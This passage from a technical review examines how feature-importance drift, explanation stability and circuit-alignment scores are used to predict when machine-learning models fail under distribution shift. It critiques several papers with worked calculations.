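Amazon offers a simpler comparison of explanations in SageMaker, its service for building and running machine-learning models. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains how the monitor ranks features by their overall importance in the training data and in live data, then compares the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let a(f) be the importance of feature f in the training data, fᵢ the feature ranked i-th there, and f′ᵢ the feature ranked i-th in live data. Then

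NDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)]

The logarithm reduces the credit for lower positions. The result is 1 when the rankings are the same and falls when features that mattered in training drop down the list.

AWS illustrates this with an invented model for college admissions:

| Feature | Importance in training | Importance in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
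| Grade point average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The live order is class rank, grades, SAT score. The numerator is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, the denominator is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.05/2 = 1.040, and the NDCG is their ratio, 0.69. The monitor raises an alert whenever the NDCG is below 0.90.

NDCG uses the live importances only to rank the features, so, like a Spearman correlation, it ignores how far apart those importances are. With two features, even a complete reversal triggers an alert only if the feature that ranked first in training had over 62% of the total importance there (own calculation).

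A threshold of 0.90 also means different things for different models, because random rankings score above zero, by an amount that depends on the training importances. In the invented five-feature example used earlier to compare stability statistics, the NDCG is 0.79, and the average over all orderings of the live features is 0.82. If the training importances were all equal, every ordering would score 1 (own calculations).

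In the swapped-range example, the average absolute SHAP value rises from 0.25 to 1 for both features of the linear model. The features were equally important in training, so the NDCG is 1 and the monitor raises no alert (own calculation). This is correct for the linear model, but the monitor would also raise no alert for decision trees that gave both features equal importance in training, and those trees would fail.

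In the thesis's experiment with a missing ethnic group, NDCG was less informative than the explanation detector. NDCG's correlation with the group's share was 0.37 for a logistic regression and 0.81 for boosted trees, compared with 0.98 for the detector with both models. Mougan attributes this to the information lost in ranking.

AWS stopped accepting new customers for SageMaker Model Monitor on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Koebler and colleagues (2024) report that Google has offered a similar monitor in Vertex AI. They argue that it is still unclear when a change in explanations reliably signals a fall in performance.

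### Estimating the loss

Decker and colleagues propose an alternative, Explanatory Performance Estimation, which first estimates the model's loss on the target and then divides the change among the features. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is.)

The method pairs target cases with source cases by optimal transport, which finds the matching that minimises a total, usually the sum of squared distances between the paired inputs. It then gives each target case the label of its matched source case and calculates the loss as if that label were correct.

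Decker and colleagues divide the change using the Shapley formula with a new v(K), the loss when the features in K have their target values and the others have the values of the source partner. Suppose the loss is 0.1 with all the source values, 0.5 after changing only the first feature, 0.1 after changing only the second, and 0.5 after changing both. The first feature then gets the whole increase of 0.4 and the second gets nothing, however much the second feature's distribution has changed (own example).

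The estimate depends on an assumption that Decker and colleagues call approximate label preservation. There must be a transformation T that turns source inputs into target inputs, and for every source input x, the distribution of labels at T(x) in the target must be within ε of the distribution at x in the source. The distance between the two is the total variation distance. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, they prove that

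|true loss − estimated loss| ≤ 2ε

This assumption differs from covariate shift. If a faulty thermometer reads one degree too high, P(y | x) changes, because a reading of 39 now means the patient's temperature is 38. But each patient's outcome is unchanged, so ε is zero and the method can handle the change.

Suppose instead that the thermometer works but the new hospital's patients are 20 years older. P(y | x) may be unchanged, but each patient would be assigned the outcome of someone 20 years younger. If the risk of that outcome rises from 10% to 30% over those 20 years, ε is at least 0.2 and the guaranteed margin of error is at least 0.4, which is too wide to be useful (own examples).

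In the swapped-range example, optimal transport pairs each target case with a source case whose x₁ is 1 lower and whose x₂ is 1 higher. Both cases have the same sum x₁ + x₂, so the borrowed labels are correct. The method would therefore correctly estimate a low error for the linear model and a high error for the decision trees. Neither the detector nor NDCG could make this distinction.

But suppose the outcome is x₁ + 2x₂ and a linear model has learned this rule. The borrowed labels are then 1 higher than the model's predictions, so the estimated squared error rises by about 1. This is a false alarm if the rule still holds in the target, but the estimate is right if faulty sensors have shifted the readings and the outcomes have not changed. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases (own calculations).

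Decker and colleagues tested their method on four image datasets with eight kinds of corruption, such as fog and added brightness. The borrowed labels were correct more than 85% of the time for every shift. To judge the explanations, they restored parts of each image and measured the correlation between the importance assigned to those parts and the resulting change in loss. This correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 for their method and from −0.01 to 0.32 for a baseline that compares ordinary SHAP values between matched cases. The baseline's correlation was lower in all 32 combinations of dataset and corruption.

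The baseline tests the same idea as Mougan's detector, that changed explanations reveal what is harming the model, although Mougan's detector compares whole distributions. In these images, the changed explanations mostly did not reveal the cause. However, the corruptions were a favourable test for Decker and colleagues' own method, because adding fog or brightness to a picture of a digit leaves its correct label unchanged (own observation). Their tabular results come from a similar kind of shift, in which values go missing.

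## Unstable importance when the environment has not changed

Importance rankings can differ between two samples of the same hospital's patients, which limits how reliable any comparison between hospitals can be. This instability may be harmless, since a ranking can change while the predictions stay good, but a ranking can also change because the model has overfitted.

### One hundred random splits

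Gan and colleagues measured how much feature-importance rankings vary when the environment has not changed, using 13 classification and 13 regression datasets. The regression datasets range from 71 genomic samples with 4,088 features to 52,397 blog posts with 280 features. For each dataset, they drew 100 random splits, trained on 70% of the cases each time, and compared the rankings of the ten most important features by average overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings.

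Their main results cover 13 combinations of a model and an importance method. The models are ridge regression (or its logistic version), a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a small neural network. The importance methods include coefficients, impurity, permutation and Shapley values.

Stability was often low, and the same method could be stable on one dataset and unstable on another. Logistic ridge regression had an average overlap of 0.806 on RNA data from tumours but only 0.224 on DNA-sequencing data, although both datasets have more features than cases. On average, random forests gave the most stable rankings, with either impurity or permutation importance, while Shapley values and the neural-network methods gave the least stable. In classification, the neural network went through its training data only twice, so some of its instability may come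 from unfinished training (own observation).

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because their chance levels differ. For random rankings of p features, the expected average overlap of the top ten is 5.5/p. That is 0.42 for the wine data, which has 13 features, and 0.0004 for the tumour data, which has 13,244 (own calculation). Most methods scored around 0.9 on the wine data, which is less impressive than a score of 0.806 on the tumour data.

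The design also understates how much two separate samples would differ. Two random training sets that each contain 70% of the cases share, on average, 70% of their members. An estimate that behaves like an average typically differs between two such sets by only 55% as much as between two sets of the same size that share no cases (own calculation).

Gan and colleagues conclude that importances are notably less stable than predictions. When they compared different models trained on the same split, every pair of classifiers agreed on more than 70% of test labels on average, but most overlaps between their top ten features were only 0.2 to 0.3. The support vector machine and logistic ridge regression agreed on 91.7% of labels and had an overlap of 0.34.

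These figures are on different scales. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases, whatever features they use (own observation). The results show that models with quite different importance rankings can make nearly the same predictions, but they don't show how much less stable the rankings are than the predictions.

### Accuracy and stable rankings

Gan and colleagues also asked whether more accurate models have more stable importances. For each dataset, they plotted the combinations' stability against their accuracy and fitted a line. Most lines were nearly flat. After correction for multiple tests, the slope was significant for only two regression datasets, Riboflavin and Bike, and two classification datasets, Statlog and Amphibians. When they fitted a line for each method across datasets instead, no slope was significant. (Two sentences in the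 appendix state the opposite for individual datasets, apparently because a "not" is missing.)

They explain only the Riboflavin result, not the one for Bike, a dataset of daily bicycle rentals. Riboflavin has 71 cases and 4,088 features, and the neural-network methods had almost zero accuracy and stability on it. A few points near zero on both axes were enough to tilt the line.

A similar analysis replaced accuracy with prediction stability, or how consistently a model predicts the same case after training on different splits. Among the regression datasets, Bike was again an exception, along with Satellite, a set of satellite-image measurements. Gan and colleagues do not explain either result. Statlog and Amphibians were again the exceptions in classification.

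The lack of a general association between accuracy and stability is only limited evidence that the two are unrelated. The 13 combinations use only six models, so each line has about six distinct accuracies, and Gan and colleagues note that these are similar on most datasets. With 13 points per line and a correction for 13 tests, only a correlation stronger than about 0.74 would be significant (own calculation). The results do support the narrower claim that, among models of similar accuracy, accuracy is a poor guide to which one has stable importances.

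In an earlier experiment, reported in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) found that more accurate models had more stable feature rankings. They used 25 binary classification datasets and lowered each model's accuracy by giving it less training data. At each sample size, they drew 200 bootstrap samples, refitted the models and compared the top ten features, giving more weight to changes near the top. The pattern appeared both in the average over the datasets and within individual datasets.

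The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Liu and Udell changed the amount of data, which affects both accuracy and stability, while Gan and colleagues compared methods at one sample size. We should therefore expect poor predictions and unstable rankings at a hospital with few patients, even if its patients come from the same distribution as those elsewhere (own inference).

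The studies disagree about SHAP. Liu and Udell found that XGBoost with SHAP gave the most stable rankings when accuracy was low, whereas Gan and colleagues found Shapley values to be among the least stable methods. The difference may come from how Gan and colleagues sum the values over cases. If they kept the signs, every feature's total in a linear model would be almost exactly zero, because SHAP values measure departures from an average. The ranking would then be mostly noise (own observation).

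### Two correlated features

A small example shows how a feature-importance ranking can be almost random while the predictions remain good. The calculations in this subsection are this report's own.

Suppose an outcome depends on two features, each with a variance of 1, that have a correlation of r = 0.95. They could be two blood tests that respond to the same illness. Both true coefficients are 0.5, the noise has a variance of σ² = 1, and a researcher fits an ordinary linear regression to n = 50 patients. The estimated coefficients b₁ and b₂ then satisfy

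SD(b₁ − b₂) = √(2σ² / [n(1 − r)]) = 0.89

SD(b₁ + b₂) = √(2σ² / [n(1 + r)]) = 0.14

These formulas assume that the sample correlation equals the population correlation. Averaging over random samples instead, with a standard result that Ma and Sun use in a proof, raises the figures slightly, to 0.92 and 0.15.

The data therefore determine the sum of the coefficients well but their difference poorly. One sample may give coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05, and another 0.05 and 0.95. The total variation distance between these importances is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. Each feature is equally likely to rank first, so two samples agree on the top feature half the time.

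The predictions change much less. We can write a prediction as

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(b₁ − b₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The badly estimated difference b₁ − b₂ is multiplied by x₁ − x₂, which is usually small (standard deviation 0.32) because the features are nearly equal. Each of the two models above has an average squared error of about 1.02 on new patients, compared with a best possible error of 1.

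Equal coefficients are a special case, since there is no correct order to find. Suppose instead that the true coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4. Two samples of 50 would give the same top feature 73% of the time if the features were uncorrelated, and 52% of the time if their correlation were 0.95. The expected squared error is 1.04 either way, so the correlation makes the ranking less stable without making the predictions worse.

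But this holds only while the two features stay correlated. If they became independent at a second hospital, x₁ − x₂ would no longer be small, and the expected error would rise from 1.04 to 1.41. This would be pure covariate shift. The unstable coefficients would have been a useful warning that the model had not learned how to divide the effect between the two features.

### When the model has overfitted

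An overfitted model also has unstable importances, but it predicts poorly even for new patients from the same hospital. Suppose there are 50 patients and 40 uncorrelated features, of which only one matters, with a coefficient of 0.5. The noise variance is again 1. An ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.2 on its training patients and 5.4 on new ones. Predicting the average outcome for everyone would give an error of 1.25.

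The ranking is poor too. The largest of the coefficients on the 39 irrelevant features is typically about 0.75 in size, which is more than the useful feature's true coefficient of 0.5. In a new sample, a different irrelevant feature will usually rank first.

The next table compares this model with the correlated pair whose true coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4. The ridge figure for the pair uses a moderate penalty, and the one for the 40 features uses the best penalty and a large-sample formula. All figures in this subsection, through the end of the lasso discussion, were calculated for this report.

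| | Correlated pair | 40 features, one useful |
|---|---|---|
| Error on new cases, n = 50 | 1.04 | 5.4 |
| Error on new cases, n = 500 | 1.004 | 1.09 |
| Error with ridge, n = 50 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

More data quickly reduces the overfitting. With 500 patients, the largest coefficient on an irrelevant feature is only about 0.1, so the useful feature almost always ranks first. The ranking within the correlated pair needs far more data to stabilise. With 500 patients, two samples agree on the pair's top feature only 64% of the time, and it would take about 2,700 patients for the feature with the larger true coefficient to rank first in 95% of samples. If the true coefficients were equal, no amount of data would make the ranking stable.

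Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, also affects the two cases differently. For the 40 features, ridge regression removes most of the extra error and improves the ranking. As the penalty grows, each ridge coefficient approaches a multiple of the feature's covariance with the outcome. That covariance averages 0.50 for the useful feature, and the largest among the irrelevant features is typically about 0.37. The useful feature therefore usually ranks first.

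For two standardised features, ridge regression never changes which coefficient is larger. It shrinks b₁ − b₂ and b₁ + b₂ by different factors but doesn't reverse the sign of either. For example, a moderate penalty turns coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05 into about 0.63 and 0.33. The importances become much more stable as measured by total variation distance, but which feature ranks first is as random as before.

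The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, can make importance even less stable. While both coefficients stay positive, it subtracts the same amount from each, so the smaller one soon reaches zero. The lasso then selects only the first blood test in one sample and only the second in another. A researcher comparing the selected features would see complete disagreement between models that predict almost equally well.

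Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, offer a more general way to separate these sources of error. They start from a model's excess risk, which is how much worse its expected error is than that of the best possible model, and divide it into three parts:

excess risk = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error occurs when no model of the chosen type can represent the true relationship. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample. Optimisation error comes from arbitrary choices during training, such as a neural network's random starting weights, which can produce different models that predict equally well. Bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, reduces estimation error. Averaging models trained from different random starts reduces optimisation error.

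Paillard and colleagues study importance measures based on differences in risk, such as leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which is how much the model's error rises when it is refitted without a feature. They argue that for flexible models, the error in these importance estimates depends mainly on the excess risk and much less on the size of the test set.

An excess risk small enough for prediction can still be too large for ranking features. In the correlated pair with equal coefficients, removing either blood test raises the best possible error by only 0.5² × (1 − 0.95²), or 0.024, because the other can mostly replace it. The fitted model's excess risk is 0.04, which is larger than the importance being measured (own calculation), so the model can't be used to tell which blood test matters more.

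Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions and then measuring feature importance in the combined model, whereas a lot of earlier work averages the importances from separate models. The results can differ greatly. For the two fitted models with coefficients (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), each feature's permutation importance, measured as the rise in squared error, averages about 0.88. Averaging their predictions gives a model with the true coefficients (0.5, 0.5), in which each feature has the correct permutation importance of 0.50 (own example).

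### Feature instability and the generalisation gap

Ma and Sun report evidence that a kind of stability does go with better generalisation. They use the feature instability (FI) described earlier, for which they remove each of the d features in turn, and instance instability (II), for which they remove each of the n training cases:

FI = (1/d) Σⱼ E[(f(x) − f⁻ʲ(x))²]

II = (1/n) Σᵢ E[(f(x) − f⁻ⁱ(x))²]

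Here f⁻ʲ is the model refitted without feature j, and f⁻ⁱ is the model refitted without case i.

In the correlated pair with equal coefficients, feature instability (FI) is about 0.024 with plenty of data, because either feature can replace the other. If the two features were uncorrelated, FI would be 0.25 (own calculation). The correlated pair has about a tenth of the FI even though its importance estimates are less reliable. For the best possible model and squared error, FI is the average LOCO importance of the features (own observation).

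To see whether FI relates to generalisation, Ma and Sun trained random forests of 256 trees on synthetic data with 500 cases and ten features. They varied tree depth and the shares of cases and features available to the trees, and repeated every setting with 500 random seeds. For each setting, they calculated FI, II and the generalisation gap, which is the squared error on new data minus the squared error on the training data. They used linear regression to predict the gap from FI and II.

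The data contained either a strong nonlinear signal from four features or a weak linear signal spread over the other six. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in the gap that each regression explained. The last column is the gain from adding FI to II.

| Signal | II alone | FI alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, four features | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.345 | 0.202 |
| Weak, six features | 0.231 | 0.546 | 0.675 | 0.444 |

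So FI added information about the gap, especially when the signal was weak and spread out. But the gains for random forests were much smaller in Ma and Sun's broader set of checks, at 0.016 for the strong signal, 0.152 for the weak one, and between 0.011 and 0.064 for four mixtures of the two. These checks used six seeds per setting, so noisier estimates may explain some of the drop (own observation).

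Other kinds of model often showed larger gains. For AdaBoost, which trains a series of models that concentrate on earlier mistakes, the gain reached 0.510 on one mixture. On four real datasets, the gain for random forests was between 0.016 and 0.100. Adding any variable to a regression can raise R² a little, so Ma and Sun also replaced FI with random noise. FI gave a larger gain than the noise did in every comparison.

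The main benchmark is synthetic, and neither it nor the real datasets involve a distribution shift. The regressions compare different settings of one learning algorithm on data from one environment. Deeper trees, for example, usually have a larger generalisation gap and may also react more strongly to the loss of a feature, so FI could partly reflect tree depth (own observation). The study gives some reason to measure FI when looking for overfitting, but it does not test whether a change in feature importance predicts failure at another hospital.

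### Stability also depends on the explanation method

Even when the data and the type of model stay the same, whether a feature ranking looks stable can depend on the importance method. *Local MDI+* (2025) fitted random forests repeatedly to the same data, changing only the random choices made during training, and counted how many different features appeared among the most important ones. Its proposed method, LMDI+, produced fewer distinct features than the methods it was compared with, so its rankings were more stable.

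Gan and colleagues found a much larger contrast on the DNA-sequencing data. Permutation importance for random forests had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method, including impurity importance for random forests, was below 0.3. The high overlap may be an artefact. In a forest with very many features, shuffling any one of them may not change a single prediction, so most permutation importances could be exactly zero. If the software lists tied features in column order, the top ten would be the same in every split (own observation).

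Elangovan and Ting (2026) make the general argument with chest X-rays in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They took three neural networks pretrained on ordinary photographs (DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3) and trained them to sort the X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the last layer of each network for ten epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned all the layers for another ten.

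Elangovan and Ting compared the same network at epochs 8 and 19. For each image, they used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ to map the regions that mattered to the prediction. Both methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal signal changed slightly. LayerCAM weights each position in the network's internal maps separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives each internal map a single overall weight. They then marked the parts of each map above 20% of the maximum and compared the marked areas from the two epochs using the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU).

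| Network | LayerCAM IoU | Grad-CAM++ IoU |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when stability is measured with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and the explanation method together. They compare reporting stability without the explanation method to reporting statistical significance without the test used.

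They also reply to three objections. The first is that researchers could choose the most suitable method for each network. They answer that no accepted criteria for this choice exist. The second is that changes in explanations do not matter if the predictions stay correct. They answer that doctors and regulators want explanations they can trust, which is a reasonable point about trust but does not address whether unstable explanations predict errors. The third is that different methods measure different things and ought to disagree. They accept this and say it is why a claim about stability should name its method.

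The argument is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the table suggests. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but 53% of the weight. That one class accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM. Without the weighting, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to about 0.02, which is negligible according to the paper's statistical appendix. Within individual classes, the order of the top two networks reverses only for pneumonia (own calculations from the published results by class).

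The claim that the maps changed while accuracy did not also needs qualification. Elangovan and Ting analysed only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so accuracy on those images could not change. On the full test set, InceptionV3's F1-score rose from 0.767 to 0.965, and its new maps may reflect better use of the images (own observation). DenseNet201 is a better example, because its maps changed with little change in performance. Its AUROC was 0.995 at both epochs and its F1-score rose only from 0.935 to 0.941, yet its maps had an IoU of about 0.7.

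Whether 0.7 is low depends on how much of each image the maps mark. Two random maps would have an IoU of about 0.67 if each marks 80% of an image, and about 0.18 if each marks 30% (own calculation). Without knowing how much the maps mark, we can't say how far these values are above chance.

In these data, the choice of statistic matters at least as much as the choice of explanation method. Elangovan and Ting also report the Pearson correlation between the maps from the two epochs. With LayerCAM, it is 0.403 for ResNet50V2, 0.368 for DenseNet201 and 0.220 for InceptionV3, which reverses their order by IoU. The order is also reversed with Grad-CAM++ (own observation). A researcher who reports that a model's explanations are stable or have changed therefore has to name both the statistic and the explanation method.

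## Comparing circuits across image domains

For neural networks, researchers can compare circuits instead of feature importances. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues do this with a Circuit Alignment Score (CAS). They claim that CAS, computed from the trained weights alone, can rank image classifiers by their accuracy in a new environment.

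Image researchers call an environment a domain. The main benchmark here, PACS, has seven object classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains a network on three domains and tests it on the fourth, the held-out domain.

### From a network to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Take a network pretrained on photographs, freeze it and insert small trainable modules called adapters. Train the adapters and a final classifying layer on labelled images from the source domains.
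2. For one class in one source domain, switch off one unit at a time and record how far the network's output for that class falls. A unit is a neuron in an adapter or, in a transformer, an attention head, which combines information from different parts of the image. Keep the K units with the largest effects in each layer.
3. Switch off each of these units again and measure the effect on those kept in the next layer. Draw a connection wherever the effect exceeds a small threshold. The resulting graph is the circuit for that class and domain.
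4. Use a graph kernel to compare each class's circuit in one domain with every class's circuit in another. The default kernel counts small branching patterns that the two graphs share, and its values run from 0 to 1.
5. Subtract the average similarity between different classes from the average similarity within the same class.

With c classes, and Sᵢⱼ for the similarity between class i's circuit in the first domain and class j's in the second, the score is

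CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/[c(c − 1)]) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ

With three source domains there are three pairs, and the network's score is the average over them.

Suppose there are two classes and the similarities are as follows (own example).

| | Dog, cartoons | Horse, cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Horse, photographs | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The same-class average is 0.75 and the cross-class average is 0.25, so the score is 0.50. It can fall in two ways. If the same-class values drop to 0.5 and 0.4, the network recognises dogs and horses differently in cartoons, which Banerjee and colleagues call circuit drift. If the cross-class values rise to 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the circuits for dogs and horses are harder to tell apart, which they call entanglement. The score is 0.20 in both cases, so a researcher has to check the matrix to see which has happened.

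The kernel may also miss rerouting, where a network computes the same thing through different neurons. The method is meant to detect this change, and Banerjee and colleagues argue that older similarity measures cannot. But they describe the kernel's inputs as the importance of each unit and the strength of each connection, which don't identify individual neurons. If a network used one set of neurons for dogs in photographs and a separate set for dogs in cartoons, with the same pattern of strengths, the two graphs would be identical and the kernel would give a similarity of 1 (own observation).

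### The test on 48 classifiers

Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on 48 classifiers, which combine four network architectures, four training methods and three regularisation settings. The architectures are a simple multilayer network, two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and MobileNetV2) and a vision transformer. The training methods are:

- empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error on the pooled source data;
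- invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty when the best final classifier differs between source domains;
- CORAL, which makes the correlations between the network's internal features similar across domains;
- DANN, which trains the features so that a second network can't tell which domain an image came from.

They compared the score with many other predictors, three of which are useful reference points here. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold on source validation images so that the share of images above it equals the network's accuracy on them. The predicted accuracy is then the share of unlabelled target images above the same threshold. This prediction will be too high if the network is often confident and wrong on the target images.

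The agreement method, ALine-D, needs a pool of networks. It measures how often pairs of networks make the same prediction on source images and on unlabelled target images, and fits a line relating the two rates. It then uses the line to convert each network's source accuracy into a predicted target accuracy. Source validation accuracy, the simplest of the three, is the share of held-out source images that a network classifies correctly.

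The next table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and accuracy on the held-out domain. Office-Home has 65 classes in four domains, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six.

| Predictor | Target data needed | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | Unlabelled images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Model agreement | Unlabelled images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
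| Source validation accuracy | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The score is ahead on all three benchmarks, although the exact values are uncertain. For DomainNet, the correlations for the six held-out domains average 0.76 (own calculation), not the reported 0.79, and an appendix on noise gives 0.725. For PACS sketches, one table gives 0.83 and a figure shows 0.88. Even the lowest DomainNet value is above the 0.62 for source validation accuracy.

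The practical gain from using alignment scores instead of source validation accuracy is smaller than one would expect from the correlations. On PACS cartoons, someone who tested the networks in order of alignment score would have found the best one within the first five, compared with seven for source validation accuracy and 18 for thresholded confidence.

The choice of K also makes the score look better. Banerjee and colleagues set K to 30 units per layer for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, in each case the value that gives the highest correlation with held-out accuracy. With 30 units on Office-Home the correlation is 0.78. On DomainNet it is 0.65 with 20 units and 0.70 with 40, so keeping the PACS setting would have removed most of the lead over source validation accuracy (own comparison). They also justify these values independently of the correlation, on the grounds that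 a circuit's own accuracy stops improving much at about that size. A user could apply that rule to source images. They say that halving or doubling K changes the correlation by less than 0.03, but their tables show a drop of about 0.05 on PACS when K is roughly halved.

### What the score needs, and what it leaves out

"From weights alone" is a poor description of the method because the second step needs images sorted by their correct class in every source domain, and the circuits consist largely of adapter neurons, which have to be trained on those domains. For a ResNet50, finding the important units takes 6,144 passes through the network per class. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the adapters make their method heavier than one that uses only weights. Their score requires labelled source data (own observation), but in an appendix they write that it doesn't, and they list this requirement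 as a disadvantage of source validation accuracy.

The score also needs several source domains. With only one, the rank correlation is about 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the benchmark and the kernel. Each circuit is then compared with itself, so every same-class similarity is 1 and the score reduces to 1 minus the average similarity between classes. Some of its predictive power therefore comes from how distinct the classes are within one domain, not from stability between domains (own observation).

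A hospital with data only from its own patients could not use the method properly. A group with labelled records from three hospitals could use it, but each model would get the same score whichever hospital the group planned to move to next, because the calculation uses no information about the target. The group can use the score to help choose between models, but not to tell whether the chosen model will fail at a particular hospital.

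The PACS results illustrate this. Banerjee and colleagues report the average score for each pair of domains:

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Art and photographs | 0.62 |
| Art and cartoons | 0.59 |
| Cartoons and photographs | 0.58 |
| Art and sketches | 0.45 |
| Cartoons and sketches | 0.37 |
| Photographs and sketches | 0.28 |

This order matches the visual similarity of the domains, so the score does respond to the size of a shift. But when sketches are held out, the source pairs are the first three in the table and average 0.60, compared with 0.47 when photographs are held out, 0.45 for cartoons and 0.41 for art (own calculations). The networks therefore look most stable when sketches are the target, so the score would give the weakest warning for the domain that Banerjee and colleagues call the hardest target.

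Banerjee and colleagues usefully estimated something close to a reliability ceiling by extracting circuits repeatedly from random subsets of the same domain. On PACS, the average dissimilarity (1 minus the kernel value) was 0.096 within a domain and 0.501 between domains, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference. On DomainNet the figures were 0.142 and 0.559. But the repeats all use the same trained network, and the study fixes the random seed throughout, so the results don't show how much the circuits would change if the network were retrained from different random starting weights (own observation).

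### Where the accuracies come from

In the main text, Banerjee and colleagues describe training each network on three domains and measuring its accuracy on the fourth. But in a footnote they say the "true" accuracies come from the repository of DomainBed, a public benchmark for training methods such as IRM and CORAL. They may mean only that the evaluation code came from there. If the accuracies themselves did, they were presumably measured on other networks, since Banerjee and colleagues trained their own adapters (own observation).

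In the tables on circuit size, held-out accuracy on PACS rises from 68.4% to 77.8% as K rises from 5 to 30. But K only determines how many units the researcher keeps in the circuit after training, so it can't affect the network's accuracy. These figures may be the accuracy of the extracted circuit run without the rest of the network. If so, at least some of the paper's correlations are with a quantity that depends on how the circuit was extracted (own observation).

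The training method alone could produce most of the correlation. Banerjee and colleagues find that ERM networks have low scores and low accuracy, IRM networks have high scores and high accuracy, and CORAL and DANN networks are in between. If the accuracies of these three groups did not overlap, a score that ranked the groups correctly but ordered the networks within each group at random would have an expected rank correlation with accuracy of 0.84 (own calculation). IRM penalises differences between source domains, so we would expect its circuits to be more alike across those domains whether or not this improves accuracy on a new one.

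Banerjee and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 among networks trained with the same method. But each correlation is based on only 12 networks, three for each architecture, and a score that only ranked the four architectures correctly would reach about 0.94 if their accuracies did not overlap (own calculation). Sorting networks by training method and architecture is useful to someone choosing between them, but these results are much weaker evidence than 48 independent networks would provide. They also do not show whether the score can distinguish between networks with similar designs and training.

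I also suggest checking IRM's lead over ERM against DomainBed's published results before relying on this finding, since the whole pattern depends on that lead.

The paper's significance test can't resolve this. It uses ten random permutations of the data, so the smallest p-value it can produce is 1/11, or about 0.09, if the observed result is counted as one of the possibilities, as is usual. The small number of permutations is a fault in the test, but it gives no reason to think the correlation is accidental, because 0.88 would be far beyond chance for 48 independent networks. The main problem is that the networks depend on each other, and more permutations of the same kind would not fix that (own observations).

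### The assumption behind the guarantee

The abstract calls the score the first "provably consistent" predictor of its kind. The proof concerns two networks with different average scores over all possible domains. If m is the difference between their averages, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one domain to another, and M is the number of randomly drawn domains, then

P(wrong order) ≤ σ² / (M · m²)

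So the more domains a researcher samples, the more likely the estimated scores are to put the two networks in the right order. With only the three source domains of PACS, the bound is often useless. If m is 0.05 and σ is 0.10 (own example), the bound is 1.33, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 5% would take 80 domains. Photographs, paintings and cartoons also aren't random draws from a population of domains.

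More importantly, the "right order" in the guarantee is the order of the networks' true alignment scores. To link this order to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that if one network has higher average accuracy across domains than another, it also has a higher average score. They say they do not prove this, and they support it with the correlation of 0.88 from the same 48 networks. The guarantee therefore adds no evidence beyond that correlation that the score predicts accuracy (own assessment).

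They do argue theoretically that if a network has perfect accuracy in every domain, its circuits for the same class must be more alike across domains than its circuits for different classes. Even if they are right, this only guarantees a positive score. Same-class similarities of 0.3 and cross-class similarities of 0.2 would satisfy the condition and give a score of 0.1. A network that recognised dogs by their fur in photographs and by their outline in sketches could have perfect accuracy and still score this low (own example). The low score would then be the same kind of false alarm as with feature importances.

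### Two earlier circuit measures

Banerjee and colleagues compare their score with two measures from *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision transformers. Both measures use unlabelled target images, so unlike the alignment score, they can vary with the target.

Dependency Depth Bias is a measure for choosing between models before deployment. Peng and colleagues derive it from a model's circuit and use it to rank models on the same target data. They report that its correlation with performance was on average 13.4% higher than that of existing label-free measures.

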